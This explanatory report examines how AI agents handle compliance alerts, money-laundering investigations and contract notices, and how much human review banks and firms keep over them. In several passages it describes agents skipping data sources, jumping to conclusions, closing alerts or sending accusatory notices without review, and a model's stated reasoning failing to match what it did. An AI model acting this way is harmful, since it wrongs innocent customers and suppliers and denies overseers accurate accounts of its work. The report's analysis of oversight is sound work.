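# AI agents acting without human review in compliance work, and where to limit their autonomy

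## What do AI agents do in compliance work, and when do they act without review?

Compliance work means making sure that an organisation and the people it deals with follow the laws, licence conditions, contracts and internal policies that apply to them. Banks, for example, look for signs of money laundering, and companies check that suppliers hold the insurance their contracts require. Much of this work begins with software that checks records against rules and raises an alert when someone may have broken one or missed an obligation. A person then has to find out whether there is a real problem and decide what to do. In 2025 and 2026, banks, software vendors and public bodies began to give AI agents parts of the work that follows an alert.

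An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and case systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on a definition. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, writing on Mondaq, describe a system that interprets an open-ended instruction, breaks the goal into steps, and calls other software to carry them out, which fits compliance well. The tools matter as much as the model, because a language model on its own can write an accusation but needs a tool such as an email account to send it.

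Regulators are building agents too. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority intends to become an "agentic regulator", and one of its agents will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is planning agents that detect consumer harm.

### From the obligation to the appeal

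In a hypothetical case, a company's contract requires a supplier to stay insured and to prove it with a certificate. The company's database shows the certificate as expired, which triggers an alert. The supplier has renewed its insurance and emailed the new certificate, but nobody has read the email. An AI agent takes up the alert, sees the old expiry date, reads the contract and drafts a notice of default. This formal message matches the database but wrongly states that the supplier has broken the contract, and it gives the supplier ten days to fix the breach.

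| Stage | In the invented supplier case | What changes for someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | The contract requires current insurance | Nothing new |
| Monitoring | Software compares expiry dates with today's date | Nothing |
| Alert | The system flags the certificate | Nothing |
| Triage | The agent ranks the alert as urgent | Nothing directly, though other alerts wait |
| Investigation | The agent reads the database and the contract | Nothing, as long as it only reads |
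| Disposition | The agent, or a person, decides to close, escalate or act | Depends on the choice |
| Outward action | The notice goes to the supplier | The supplier faces an accusation and a deadline |
| Appeal | The supplier sends the renewal again and objects | The company may withdraw the notice |

Agents already work at several of these stages. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025), a law firm's guide for community banks, describes agents that track changes in federal and state rules and draft revisions to a bank's policies. The firm advises that a person approve every revision. Misreading a rule causes no immediate harm, but every later alert depends on that reading.

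Monitoring has traditionally run on fixed rules. In anti-money-laundering (AML) work, these rules can catch most of what they should, but they also produce many false positives, which are alerts about people who did nothing wrong, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). Datos Insights put the industry's false-positive rate at 90% to 95% in 2023, as reported in The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Triage, the first sorting of alerts by urgency, is therefore an obvious place to use an agent.

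Agents also sort alerts outside banking. Microsoft offers an agent that assesses alerts about possible data leaks and sorts them into four categories, based on how sensitive the data are and how likely they are to leave the organisation. In a Microsoft demonstration, a triage agent cut a queue of 200 alerts, including some about risky behaviour by insiders, to 40 that needed attention. Although the agent only sorted the alerts, it largely determined which ones a busy analyst would look at that day, and a real breach among the other 160 could go unreviewed for a long time.

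Investigation comes next, followed by the disposition, which is the decision that ends work on an alert. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) lists the possible outcomes at a UK bank: closure, escalation or a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency. A bank must file a SAR when it suspects money laundering or another crime.

Agents can do much of the work of drafting without affecting anyone. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), specialised agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, gather outside intelligence and write the narrative part of a SAR. Another agent checks the text's quality, and human investigators review and refine it. The customer's position changes only if the bank files the report. Similarly, the supplier's notice has no effect as a draft, but a single call to the email tool sends it unchanged. IMDA lists sending communications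 as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. The company can withdraw its notice, but by then the supplier has read it and may have called a lawyer.

Official descriptions leave out appeal more easily than any other stage. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, lists five components of a monitoring and reporting system: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the report, and watching for continued activity. None of the five gives the customer a hearing. The invented supplier can object because the notice contains the accusation, but someone who doesn't know that an alert exists can't respond to it.

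### Closing an alert is an action

If the agent closes an alert, no message goes out and nobody complains. In the invented case, if the insurance really had lapsed and the agent had marked the alert as resolved, the company would probably find out after an accident.

Human staff have long closed alerts too readily. In 2012, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, penalized HSBC's US bank. According to the decision, quoted by the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2018), the investigating department was so short of people that thousands of alerts piled up, and staff often cleared alerts without adequate review. Suspicious activity can also fail to reach staff at all. In October 2026, US authorities announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank had framed a 2021 recalibration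 of its monitoring around "case load reduction" and treated some loss of suspicious activity reports (SARs) as "permissible". The US Treasury found that the bank knew for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The case concerned thresholds and risk weights and involved no AI agent, but an agent that closes alerts too readily would do the same kind of harm and be just as hard to notice.

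Decisions not to file a SAR can leave little record. US examiners check whether a bank has procedures for documenting these decisions, according to FFIEC. But the law does not require a bank to document them, according to KPMG's summary of answers to common questions that NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, published with other agencies that October. The answers did not change existing requirements. An agent could improve the record because it can easily log every query. Its stated reasons should be treated with more caution, because a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, according to IMDA.

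### What an agent adds to fixed rules

A fixed rule might send the supplier a standard reminder if the expiry date has passed. Because the rule does the same thing every time, a fault in it affects every supplier that matches, but whoever finds the fault in one case can find the rest with a database query.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes instead of following a sequence written in advance. In *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real incidents of blockchain money laundering, the agent starts with a case description, a time window and some initial clues. In each round, the language model receives general guidance, a list of available operations and the full case history so far, and it picks one or more operations, such as a query about transfers. The results go into the history and affect the next choice. The investigation ends when the model makes no further calls and submits a valid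 result, so the model also decides when it has enough evidence. In the supplier case, the agent makes that decision after checking the database and never looks for a newer certificate.

The agent also writes its own text, so one supplier might get a friendly reminder while another with the same lapse gets a notice of default that cites the wrong clause. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents perform when they repeat a task. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of tests, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service with refunds and cancellations. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, and computed (2*p* − 1)², then averaged over the tasks. Three successes out of five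 give a score of 0.04, and five out of five give 1. Five failures also give 1 because the measure ignores whether the agent was right, so a faulty fixed rule run five times on the same record would score 1 too.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues note makes compliance auditing harder. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording of the instruction. Newer models broke fewer constraints in the customer service test, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Neither set of tests involved compliance alerts, and each used a single software set-up around the models, so the scores are of little use for estimating the error rate of any particular compliance product. They do support the narrower point that one correct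 run is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Some errors come from faulty records, which would mislead a rule as well as an agent. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security and compliance questionnaires from a client's past answers, policies and evidence files. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the agent gave inaccurate answers early in development when the files held several versions of a document, some of them expired, or when an old questionnaire relied on documents that had since lapsed. The team then organised the sources so that version and expiry date determined which documents the agent could use. Sorting by date would not help the invented supplier, whose valid certificate never reached the database.

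### Range of action and freedom to decide

Singapore's framework for agentic AI separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often conflate when they describe an agent as more or less "autonomous". The government launched the framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, including whether it can reach outside systems and whether it can change records or only read them. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its goal. It depends on how far people are involved and on whether the agent's instructions set out a detailed procedure or ask it to use its own judgement.

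An agent's freedom to choose its steps is separate from its permission to act. An agent with read-only access cannot send a notice, however freely it investigates the supplier, while one that follows a rigid five-step procedure can send a wrong notice if the fifth step is "send". The permission to send exposes the supplier to that error, although more freedom does make an agent less predictable, as IMDA warns.

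In a case study from OCBC, a Singapore bank, AI agents at its private banking subsidiary read tax submissions, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. Each agent performs a narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People check the results along the way, and human reviewers do the final validation and approval.

For the involvement of people, IMDA distinguishes four degrees. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

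| Degree | When a person must agree | In the invented supplier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | An analyst approves each database query, the draft and the sending |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps; the person can take over at any time | The agent investigates alone; an analyst approves changes to the supplier's record and edits the notice before it goes out |
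| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures | The agent updates records and sends reminders alone; a notice of default waits for approval |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never; people may audit the actions later | The agent sends the notice; an analyst may see it in next month's sample |

The two middle rows differ mainly in what counts as "significant" or "critical", which each organisation has to define for itself. A company that classed the notice as routine correspondence could claim the third degree even if the effect on its supplier matched the fourth.

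### How the human check disappears

Sigma360 sells an agent that compares alerts with customer records to clear false matches. Clients can configure it either to recommend a result or to close alerts by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025). Banks have bought or built both kinds of system. FIS's agent cannot close a case without an analyst's confirmation, while Starling has not disclosed how far people review its agent's decisions. According to the Mondaq article, which discusses consumer agents, whether an agent confirms each action or acts freely once configured matters enormously for authority and liability.

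Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives broader figures. It analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and customers may have had reviewers whom Anthropic could not see. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

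The 0.8% is less reassuring for compliance than it looks, because it counts individual tool calls. A workflow that makes 124 look-ups and then sends one email produces that share, even though every run ends in an outward action. Counts of tool calls can't show how many cases end in a notice or how many of those notices a person read first, which is what matters to a supplier.

People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience with them. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer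 can often correct before anyone else uses it, but a person supervising an agent that emails a notice of default has to interrupt it before it sends the email.

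## How far do banks let agents decide money-laundering alerts?

A hypothetical café owner usually deposits about £2,000 a week in cash. One week she deposits £14,000, and the next day she sends most of it to Italy. A monitoring rule compares this with her usual pattern and raises an alert. In a bank without agents, an analyst would then collect her account history, device and login data, earlier alerts, details of the recipient, and the file from the bank's identity and background checks ("know your customer", or KYC, checks). The analyst would close the alert, escalate it or prepare a SAR, and record why. Investigation and documentation account for most of the cost, according to The Paypers (2026), and backlogs build up at these stages when alerts grow faster than staff.

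The café owner has sold her delivery van for cash and bought an espresso machine from a maker in Milan. The bank's records don't show this, so whoever handles the alert has to ask her or judge whether the payments make sense for a café.

OnePay, a US financial services company, has described how its agent handles such a case. The alert starts the investigation automatically. The agent loads the company's compliance procedures and collects the customer's profile, risk scores and full transaction history. It then compares these with known patterns of crime and the company's risk thresholds, without fetching any more internal data. Next, it searches the open web and writes a report recommending how to resolve the alert. A log records the data it pulled and the analysis it ran. A human analyst makes the final decision on every case.

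OnePay fixed the order of these phases because early on, under looser instructions, the agent skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. It also misapplied policies, almost always because the policies were ambiguous, and OnePay rewrote those passages for both the agent and its human analysts. An analyst who reads only the finished report could easily miss a skipped source, because the report can look complete without it, but the log would show the gap. OnePay gives no error rates, so its account doesn't show how often the analysts overrule the agent.

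### Starling's 17 seconds

Starling, a UK online bank, describes a system that goes further. In autumn 2026 it deployed an agent that receives an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The agent runs inside the bank's core banking system, so it can read live data and past behaviour without waiting for other systems. Bernadette Smith, the bank's chief customer and banking officer, expects financial crime compliance to come to depend on agents like this one rather than on larger teams of analysts or faster rules.

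An analyst could hardly review a case within those 17 seconds, so any human check would have to come after the agent's decision. Starling has not disclosed how much checking takes place. The decision might wait in a queue until an analyst confirms it, which would be close to OnePay's practice. It might instead take effect at once, in which case the agent alone determines whether anyone at the bank looks at the case again.

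The Paypers lists other details that Starling has kept private: how many alerts the agent handles, its false-positive rate, how long investigations took before the agent was introduced, and whether it runs on the bank's own model or another company's. Without the earlier investigation times, outsiders can't work out how much time the agent saves. Other companies' figures are little help because they cover different kinds of work. One vendor puts an average investigation at about five minutes, while OnePay says one can take hours or days.

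The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling £28,959,426 for failings in how it screened customers against sanctions lists and for repeatedly breaching a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers. The bank had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept pace. According to The Paypers, the FCA found that Starling had no management information on the volume and trends of its sanctions alerts, and no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems. These failings predate the agent and are not evidence about its quality, but a bank that lets an agent decide alerts needs both the information and the testing method. Starling may well have them now, but it has not published results that would let outsiders check.

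The same bank requires a person to approve payments. Customers can ask Starling's assistant aloud to pay a tradesperson, and it prepares the payment, but no money moves until the customer taps the screen, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026). This check takes little effort because the customer is already holding the phone and knows whom she meant to pay. Checking an alert takes more work because the analyst has to reconstruct what a stranger was doing.

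### Which alerts an agent may close

Vendors offer banks different degrees of autonomy. Flagright offers two, which its co-founder Madhu Nadig explained in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*. Its agents can prepare a case for an analyst, which Nadig says cuts the average investigation from about five minutes to one. They can also investigate and close low-risk alerts alone, and he says they could clear a large backlog of these within minutes. Bretton's *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* describes a similar split, with human review for high-risk work and automatic closing for lower-risk decisions. Banks can automate more as their confidence grows. Hummingbird (2026), by contrast, says its two new agents do most of the routine work while analysts stay fully in control.

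There is a serious case for closing alerts automatically. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and the time analysts spend documenting them leaves less for the few that matter. A backlog is also dangerous, because nobody is reading the suspicious alerts in it. Human review under pressure can be poor too, as it was at HSBC's US bank.

A bank has to label an alert low-risk before the investigation, using the customer's file and the monitoring data. Competent money launderers try to look ordinary in those records, so the label is least reliable for the people the bank most wants to find. Flagright's set-up adds another risk because the software configures the agent from written procedures that the client uploads, although the client can review the result before deployment. OnePay discovered ambiguities in its own procedures only when the agent misapplied them. An analyst was there to catch the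 mistake, but an agent that closes alerts alone could apply the same misreading to thousands of cases.

Commerzbank, a large German bank, leaves decisions on money-laundering alerts to its staff. "All judgments remain with our team," Hans-Georg Beyer, its former group chief compliance officer, said in an October 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. Commerzbank also works with the vendor Hawk on an AI-driven anti-money-laundering system, CFOtech reports. Such a system can still influence what the team reviews, because analysts don't get an alert for a payment it doesn't flag.

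KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 US compliance leaders in 2026, claims that regulators won't accept AI as the final actor on a case. An interviewee at a large bank said more narrowly that a computer can't be the last actor in the log of a decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Most alerts never reach that decision, so the narrower limit wouldn't stop agents from closing them without human review. KPMG also reports that agents eliminate 80% to 90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening. If no person confirms those results, agents are already the final actors on most of the queue. KPMG doesn't say whether anyone does, and it sells banks the human investigators it says they need. Whether US rules on models and SARs support KPMG's claim is a separate legal question.

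### McKinsey's numbers

The most widely quoted figures on labour saved come from McKinsey, which advises banks on these projects and has an interest in their success. Its October 2026 report estimates that agents could cut the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30% to 50%, according to The Tribune. McKinsey also says it has seen banks reduce human processing time by more than 40%. The agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports, measured against a predefined checklist. But a report can cover the café owner's account history, as a checklist might require, and still reach the wrong conclusion about her.

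McKinsey has lowered its expectations. Its earlier article, *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, put the possible productivity gain at 200% to 2,000%, since one person could supervise 20 or more agents. People would handle only the most complex cases, typically fewer than 15% to 20% of the total, and check a sample of the rest. By October 2026, productivity had about doubled in the projects McKinsey had worked on, a gain of roughly 100%, according to *McKinsey*, an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. These results came mainly from European banks in 2025 and 2026. McKinsey now also stresses that people must assess an agent's findings and remain responsible for decisions, and says that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality checks and traceability.

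In published evaluations, agents gave the same answer to the same input between 72% and 100% of the time, according to a second McKinsey report from the same month, as summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. One bank that ran ten such evaluations had set its minimum at 70%, below the lowest published result.

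That bank was testing the onboarding of new customers, so its figures aren't error rates for money-laundering alerts. But CafeF reports that agents did better on tasks that are easy to check against data and worse on those that need judgement, such as deciding whether someone's behaviour is reasonable or whether a negative news story is about the right person. The café owner's alert depends on that kind of judgement, so the results are still a reason for caution.

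Cost pushes banks to check agents' work less. According to The Tribune, when an agent performs a customer service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost and the language model 20% to 25%. McKinsey lists checking samples instead of every output as one way to save money, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about risk and compliance as well as efficiency.

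### A silent error and a loud one

An agent can close an alert about a real criminal, or it can act against someone who did nothing wrong. The bank may not discover the first kind of error for years.

The second error can harm the customer immediately. If the bank freezes the café owner's account, she can't pay her staff, rent or wholesaler. If it closes the account, she has to find another bank and explain why the last one dropped her. The bank may also be unable to tell her the reason, because SARs are confidential. She will at least notice and complain, which gives the bank a chance to find the mistake if her complaint reaches a person who can reopen the case rather than another automated system.

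The hypothetical figures below illustrate both errors over one month. A bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are truly suspicious. Its agent closes 9,000 and escalates 1,000.

| | Agent closes | Agent escalates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly suspicious | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Innocent | 8,980 | 520 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

This agent performs well, finding 96% of the suspicious cases and cutting the analysts' queue by nine-tenths, but 520 of the 1,000 alerts it escalates are about innocent people. If analysts investigate all 1,000, those 520 customers may never know that the bank had doubts about them. If the bank lets the agent freeze accounts itself, they could all lose access to their money in a single month. The agent can therefore be acceptable for filtering alerts but harmful if it also decides what to do about them.

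The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of such an agent. The agent gets 9,460 of 10,000 alerts right, or 94.6%, but software that closed every alert without reading it would get 95% right. The bank that set a 70% minimum for consistency also set an 80% minimum for accuracy. That may suit onboarding, but for alerts like these, a system that never finds a criminal would meet it.

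Figures for the second error are hard to find. Starling has not published its agent's false-positive rate, and OnePay's account doesn't mention mistaken freezes or closures. Nobody outside these companies can tell how many innocent customers, if any, an agent's mistake has affected. The large penalties against HSBC, Bank of America and Starling were all for letting too much through. A bank that looks only at such fines has a reason to escalate when in doubt and to treat harm to innocent customers as secondary. But analysts' time costs money, which gives banks a reason to close more alerts.

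### What a 2% sample finds

Suppose the bank lets its agent close the 9,000 alerts alone and checks a random 2% of them afterwards. Ankura's *The Cinderella Effect* (2025), written by a consultancy that sells quality-control software, mocks this sort of routine, in which a junior analyst reviews 2% of cases and finds what everyone already knew was broken. In this example, the sample contains 180 closures. Since 20 of the 9,000 are wrong, the sample will contain an average of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrong closures.

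The chance that the sample misses all 20 is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%. So in about two months out of three, even a reviewer who judged every file correctly would report no errors. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean sample of 180 only supports the claim that fewer than about 1.7% of closures are wrong, or about 150 of the 9,000. The bank could easily mistake that result for proof that the agent works.

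The bank would have to read about 1,250 closures to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 errors. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 hours, compared with 15 hours for the 180.

Targeted sampling can find more errors in the same 15 hours. The bank could select 900 closures where a mistake is more likely or more serious, such as those involving large transfers abroad or recently opened accounts. If 15 of the 20 errors are in that group, a random 180 from it should contain three of them, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 96%. If the bank has chosen the wrong features and the group holds only two of the errors, the expected number is 0.4, the same as before. The bank also can't use the error rate in this group to estimate the rate in the other 8,100 closures, so it still needs to draw part of its sample at random from all closures.

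The bank can also choose which closed alerts to review by having the agent process each one again and sending an analyst those for which the answer changes. This costs the bank fairly little because it requires no list of correct answers. But if the agent were as inconsistent as the weakest in McKinsey's figures, analysts would receive about a quarter of the closures, or some 2,250 files. The check would also miss any error that the agent repeats every time.

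Testing an agent on known cases avoids the main weakness of sampling, which is that wrong closures are so rare among right ones. The bank takes, say, 200 past cases that it knows to be suspicious and runs them through the agent as if they were new. An agent that misses 4% of suspicious cases, as in the invented example, would close about eight of them. The test gives the bank a usable estimate of the miss rate before the agent handles a live alert, and the bank can repeat it whenever the model or the instructions change. But the test set contains only cases the bank caught, so it won't include any laundering method that its staff have never recognised.

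Flagright offers a broader version of this test. A client can run the agent on historical alerts and compare the results with its analysts' decisions before choosing whether to deploy it. The test's value depends on how sound those decisions were. If a bank's staff cleared alerts too readily, an agent that wrongly closes the same alerts will score well.

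## What damage can a notice do when nobody checked it?

The hypothetical supplier knows it is insured when it receives the notice of default, with its ten-day deadline. But it has to assume that the company means what it wrote, because it doesn't know that an agent wrote and sent the notice without anybody at the company reading it.

The legal effect of an unchecked notice depends on the contract and the law that governs it. English and American courts have long ruled on notices that people sent by mistake or without grounds, and those rulings are the best available guide to notices that an AI agent sends.

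### From the notice to the end of the contract

Many contracts let a party end the agreement over a breach only after it has demanded a remedy in writing and given the other side time to provide one. The German manufacturer Schuler had such a contract with Wickman, the sole seller of its presses in Britain. Wickman had promised to visit six large customers every week but missed some visits. Schuler ended the contract without using the remedy clause, which allowed 60 days to remedy a breach after a written demand. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that Schuler had no right to do so. If the invented supplier really had let its insurance lapse, the agent's email could have served as the written demand under a clause like this, giving the company the right to end the contract ten days later.

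But the supplier was insured all along, and in English law a default notice generally has no such effect if there was no default. The House of Lords considered this in *Concord Trust v Law Debenture* (2005). Bondholders wanted their trustee to demand early repayment from the Polish group Elektrim, and the trustee feared that Elektrim would sue if there turned out to be no default. The court thought the risk fanciful, because a demand without grounds would be ineffective and sending it would not in itself break the contract.

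The supplier's ten days never began, so it can't lose the contract by letting them pass. But it can't be certain of that until the company backs down or a court agrees. Few businesses would risk an important customer on their own reading of a clause, so the supplier will probably pay a lawyer. If sending the notice didn't breach the contract, the supplier may have no right to recover the lawyer's fee, though the contract's wording or another country's law could change that.

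The notice can also affect the supplier's other contracts. Under a cross-default clause, a lender may treat a default under one agreement as a default under its own. The cross-default clause in the 2002 ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract for derivatives, covers borrowed money above an agreed threshold, so a dispute about an insurance certificate wouldn't trigger it. But a loan agreement may require the supplier to tell its bank about any notice of default it receives under an important contract, even if the accusation is false. In the invented case, the supplier reports the notice, and the bank postpones a decision on the supplier's credit line.

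The company takes a risk too if it acts on its own notice. Suppose the ten days pass, the database still shows the old date, and the agent sends a second email that ends the contract. The company had no grounds to end it, so it may be the party in breach. In *Federal Commerce v Molena Alpha* (1979), shipowners who disputed deductions from their hire payments ordered their captains to withhold shipping documents that the charterers needed. The owners had taken legal advice and believed they were within their rights. The House of Lords held that the owners had repudiated the contracts, meaning they had shown they would not perform them as agreed, so the charterers could end them.

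Sending a mistaken notice in good faith isn't always a repudiation of the contract. In *Woodar v Wimpey* (1980), a buyer of land tried to withdraw under a clause that did not allow it. Three of the five judges held that this was not a repudiation, because the buyer had relied on the contract's terms and had not refused to be bound by them. Much therefore depends on what else the sender does, and a company that only sends a mistaken notice is in a safer position than one that also stops paying.

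The agent could have protected the company's position with a milder message asking for the current certificate, which the supplier could have answered with one email. Under section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in nearly all of the United States, a party with reasonable grounds for doubt may demand in writing that the other side give assurance that it will perform. If the other side doesn't adequately answer a justified demand within a reasonable time, up to 30 days, that failure counts as a repudiation of the contract.

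### What a retraction repairs

On the sixth day, someone at the company finds the certificate and withdraws the notice. This normally settles the legal dispute. Section 2-611 of the UCC lets a party take back a repudiation until its next performance is due, unless the other side has already cancelled, materially changed its position or made clear that it regards the repudiation as final. A notice of default is usually less than a repudiation, so it should be easier to withdraw. In practice, though, the supplier has had six days to react and may already have changed its position.

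| Day | What happens in the invented case | What the withdrawal on day six repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The supplier receives the notice | The threat to the contract ends |
| 2 | A lawyer reads the contract for the supplier | Nothing, unless the company offers to pay the fee |
| 3 | The supplier reports the notice to its bank, which postpones the credit decision | The bank can resume, but the supplier has lost time |
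| 4 | The supplier expects to lose the contract and promises its spare capacity to another customer | Nothing; the capacity is no longer available |
| 5 | The company's purchasing software lowers the supplier's rating because of the default | Nothing, until someone corrects the record |

The company can easily overlook the lower rating because it arose inside its own systems. A purchasing agent that compares bids next year would find a default in the supplier's history and might not have access to the email that withdrew it. To undo the mistake properly, the company has to apologise and correct the database and every record that drew on it.

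Under English law, the company can suspend the deadline before it has found out who is right. In *Hughes v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), a landlord gave his tenant six months to carry out repairs, then began negotiating to buy back the lease. The House of Lords held that the six months did not run during the negotiations. If the company promptly replied that it was looking into the supplier's objection and would not enforce the deadline in the meantime, the effect would probably be similar. But somebody would have to read the objection first, and the certificate went unread in the same company's inbox.

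A delay before sending, during which the company can still cancel the notice, would avoid all five effects in the table, but only if someone checks the notice in that time.

### How a report about one page shut down itch.io

A mistaken or exaggerated report can disrupt far more than its target once it reaches another company, as an outage at Itch.io showed in 2024. Independent developers sell more than 200,000 video games on the site, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Itch.io Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*. Overnight from 8 to 9 December, a report about a single page caused the site's domain name to stop working for several hours.

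An itch.io user had made a page about *Funko Fusion*, a video game based on Funko's toy figurines. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, described it as a fan page with screenshots and links to the game's official site. Funko described a page "imitating the Funko Fusion development website" (Video Games Chronicle, *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*, 2024). These descriptions suggest different offences, since a fan page might infringe a trademark or copyright, while a convincing imitation of an official site could deceive visitors.

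Funko uses a company called BrandShield to look for misuse of its brand online. BrandShield's AI-driven software detected the page, and reports went to Linode, which hosted the site, and to iwantmyname, the registrar for itch.io's domain name. Corcoran says the reports alleged "fraud and phishing". Phishing means imitating a trusted organisation to steal passwords or other data.

Corcoran says he removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed the case, but he heard nothing from iwantmyname. About five days later the domain went down. He found its status set to "serverHold", which removes a domain from the internet's address system. The website itself kept running, and anyone who knew its numerical address could reach it, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*.

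The registrar's side is known only second-hand. According to Slashdot's summary of an interview with Corcoran in the games magazine Polygon, the registrar's owner later told him that the domain had gone down because Corcoran's reply never arrived. Corcoran says he received no reminder or warning before the domain went down. Techdirt quotes an unattributed statement that the site returned "after the registrant finally responded to our notice". The registrant is the domain's holder, here itch.io. If the statement came from the registrar, it fits the owner's claim about the missing reply but not Corcoran's account of when he answered.

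BrandShield and Funko both said they had asked for the removal of one page, not the whole site. BrandShield called the outage "a decision made by the service providers". It also told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*). Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the main complaint, because a correct finding of infringement doesn't justify a report of fraud. Techdirt found no explanation for the phishing label in any of the coverage. Corcoran suspects that BrandShield deliberately chose the label to get a faster response, but he has offered no proof.

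### What is known about human checks

BrandShield says that its software detects possible threats, after which "Cybersecurity Threat hunters and IP lawyers decide on what actions should be taken", according to GamesRadar+'s *Indie game marketplace Itch.io goes down* (2024). That is the company's general process, and BrandShield has not said whether a person read this particular report, or whether a person or the software chose the word "phishing". PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* reports finding no clear promise on BrandShield's website that qualified people check takedown requests.

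Outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer approved the report. If one did, a human check failed, and if nobody did, BrandShield's general description doesn't fit what happened.

Even less is known about the registrar. Corcoran assumes that nobody closed the ticket, so an automatic system disabled the domain after a set number of days. This is a plausible guess from a customer looking at a status field. But the field showed "serverHold", a standard code that is applied by a registry, the organization that runs a whole domain ending such as .io. A registrar would normally use "clientHold". Corcoran saw the code in the registrar's control panel, and his account of the owner's explanation also points to the registrar, but it remains unclear who or what switched off the domain.

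BrandShield's own measure of quality is also little help in judging whether its reports are accurate. According to Slashdot, the company advertises that it detects and removes brand impersonations "with over 98% success". A removal rate shows how often material disappears after a report. Itch.io took the page down even though Corcoran objected to the report, so the case could count as a success.

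### Why the second step made the error bigger

If Corcoran is right about the registrar, two automated steps ran in sequence, and nobody corrected the result between them. BrandShield's software found the page and perhaps labelled it. The registrar's software then disabled the domain because no reply had been recorded, without checking whether the page was fraudulent or still existed. By Corcoran's account the page had been gone for days, so anyone who opened the reported address before disabling the domain would have found nothing there.

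The available remedy also became broader at each step. Itch.io could delete the page and keep everything else. A registrar can forward a complaint to its customer, but can itself only suspend the entire domain. ARTICLE 19 (2026), an organisation that campaigns for free expression, compares this to damming a river to catch a few fish. BrandShield's defence that it asked for the removal of one page is weaker than it sounds, because it sent the request to a company that could not remove just one page.

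A second step can reduce the number of errors and still increase the damage. In an invented example, a brand protection company sends registrars 10,000 reports about single pages, of which 200 are wrong. In 180 of those cases, the website's owner replies and the registrar records the reply. In the other 20, the reply gets lost and the registrar disables the domain. If each domain holds 1,000 pages, these suspensions take down 20,000 pages, 100 times the number wrongly reported. Counting only wrong suspensions gives an error rate of 0.2%, which registrars might find satisfactory.

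The hypothetical supplier could run into the same problem at its bank. Suppose the bank uses an agent to read borrowers' reports, and this agent lowers the credit limit of anyone who reports a default notice. It can see the notice but not the insurance certificate, so it would lower the supplier's limit. The supplier would then be short of cash because the company's agent made a mistake about one document.

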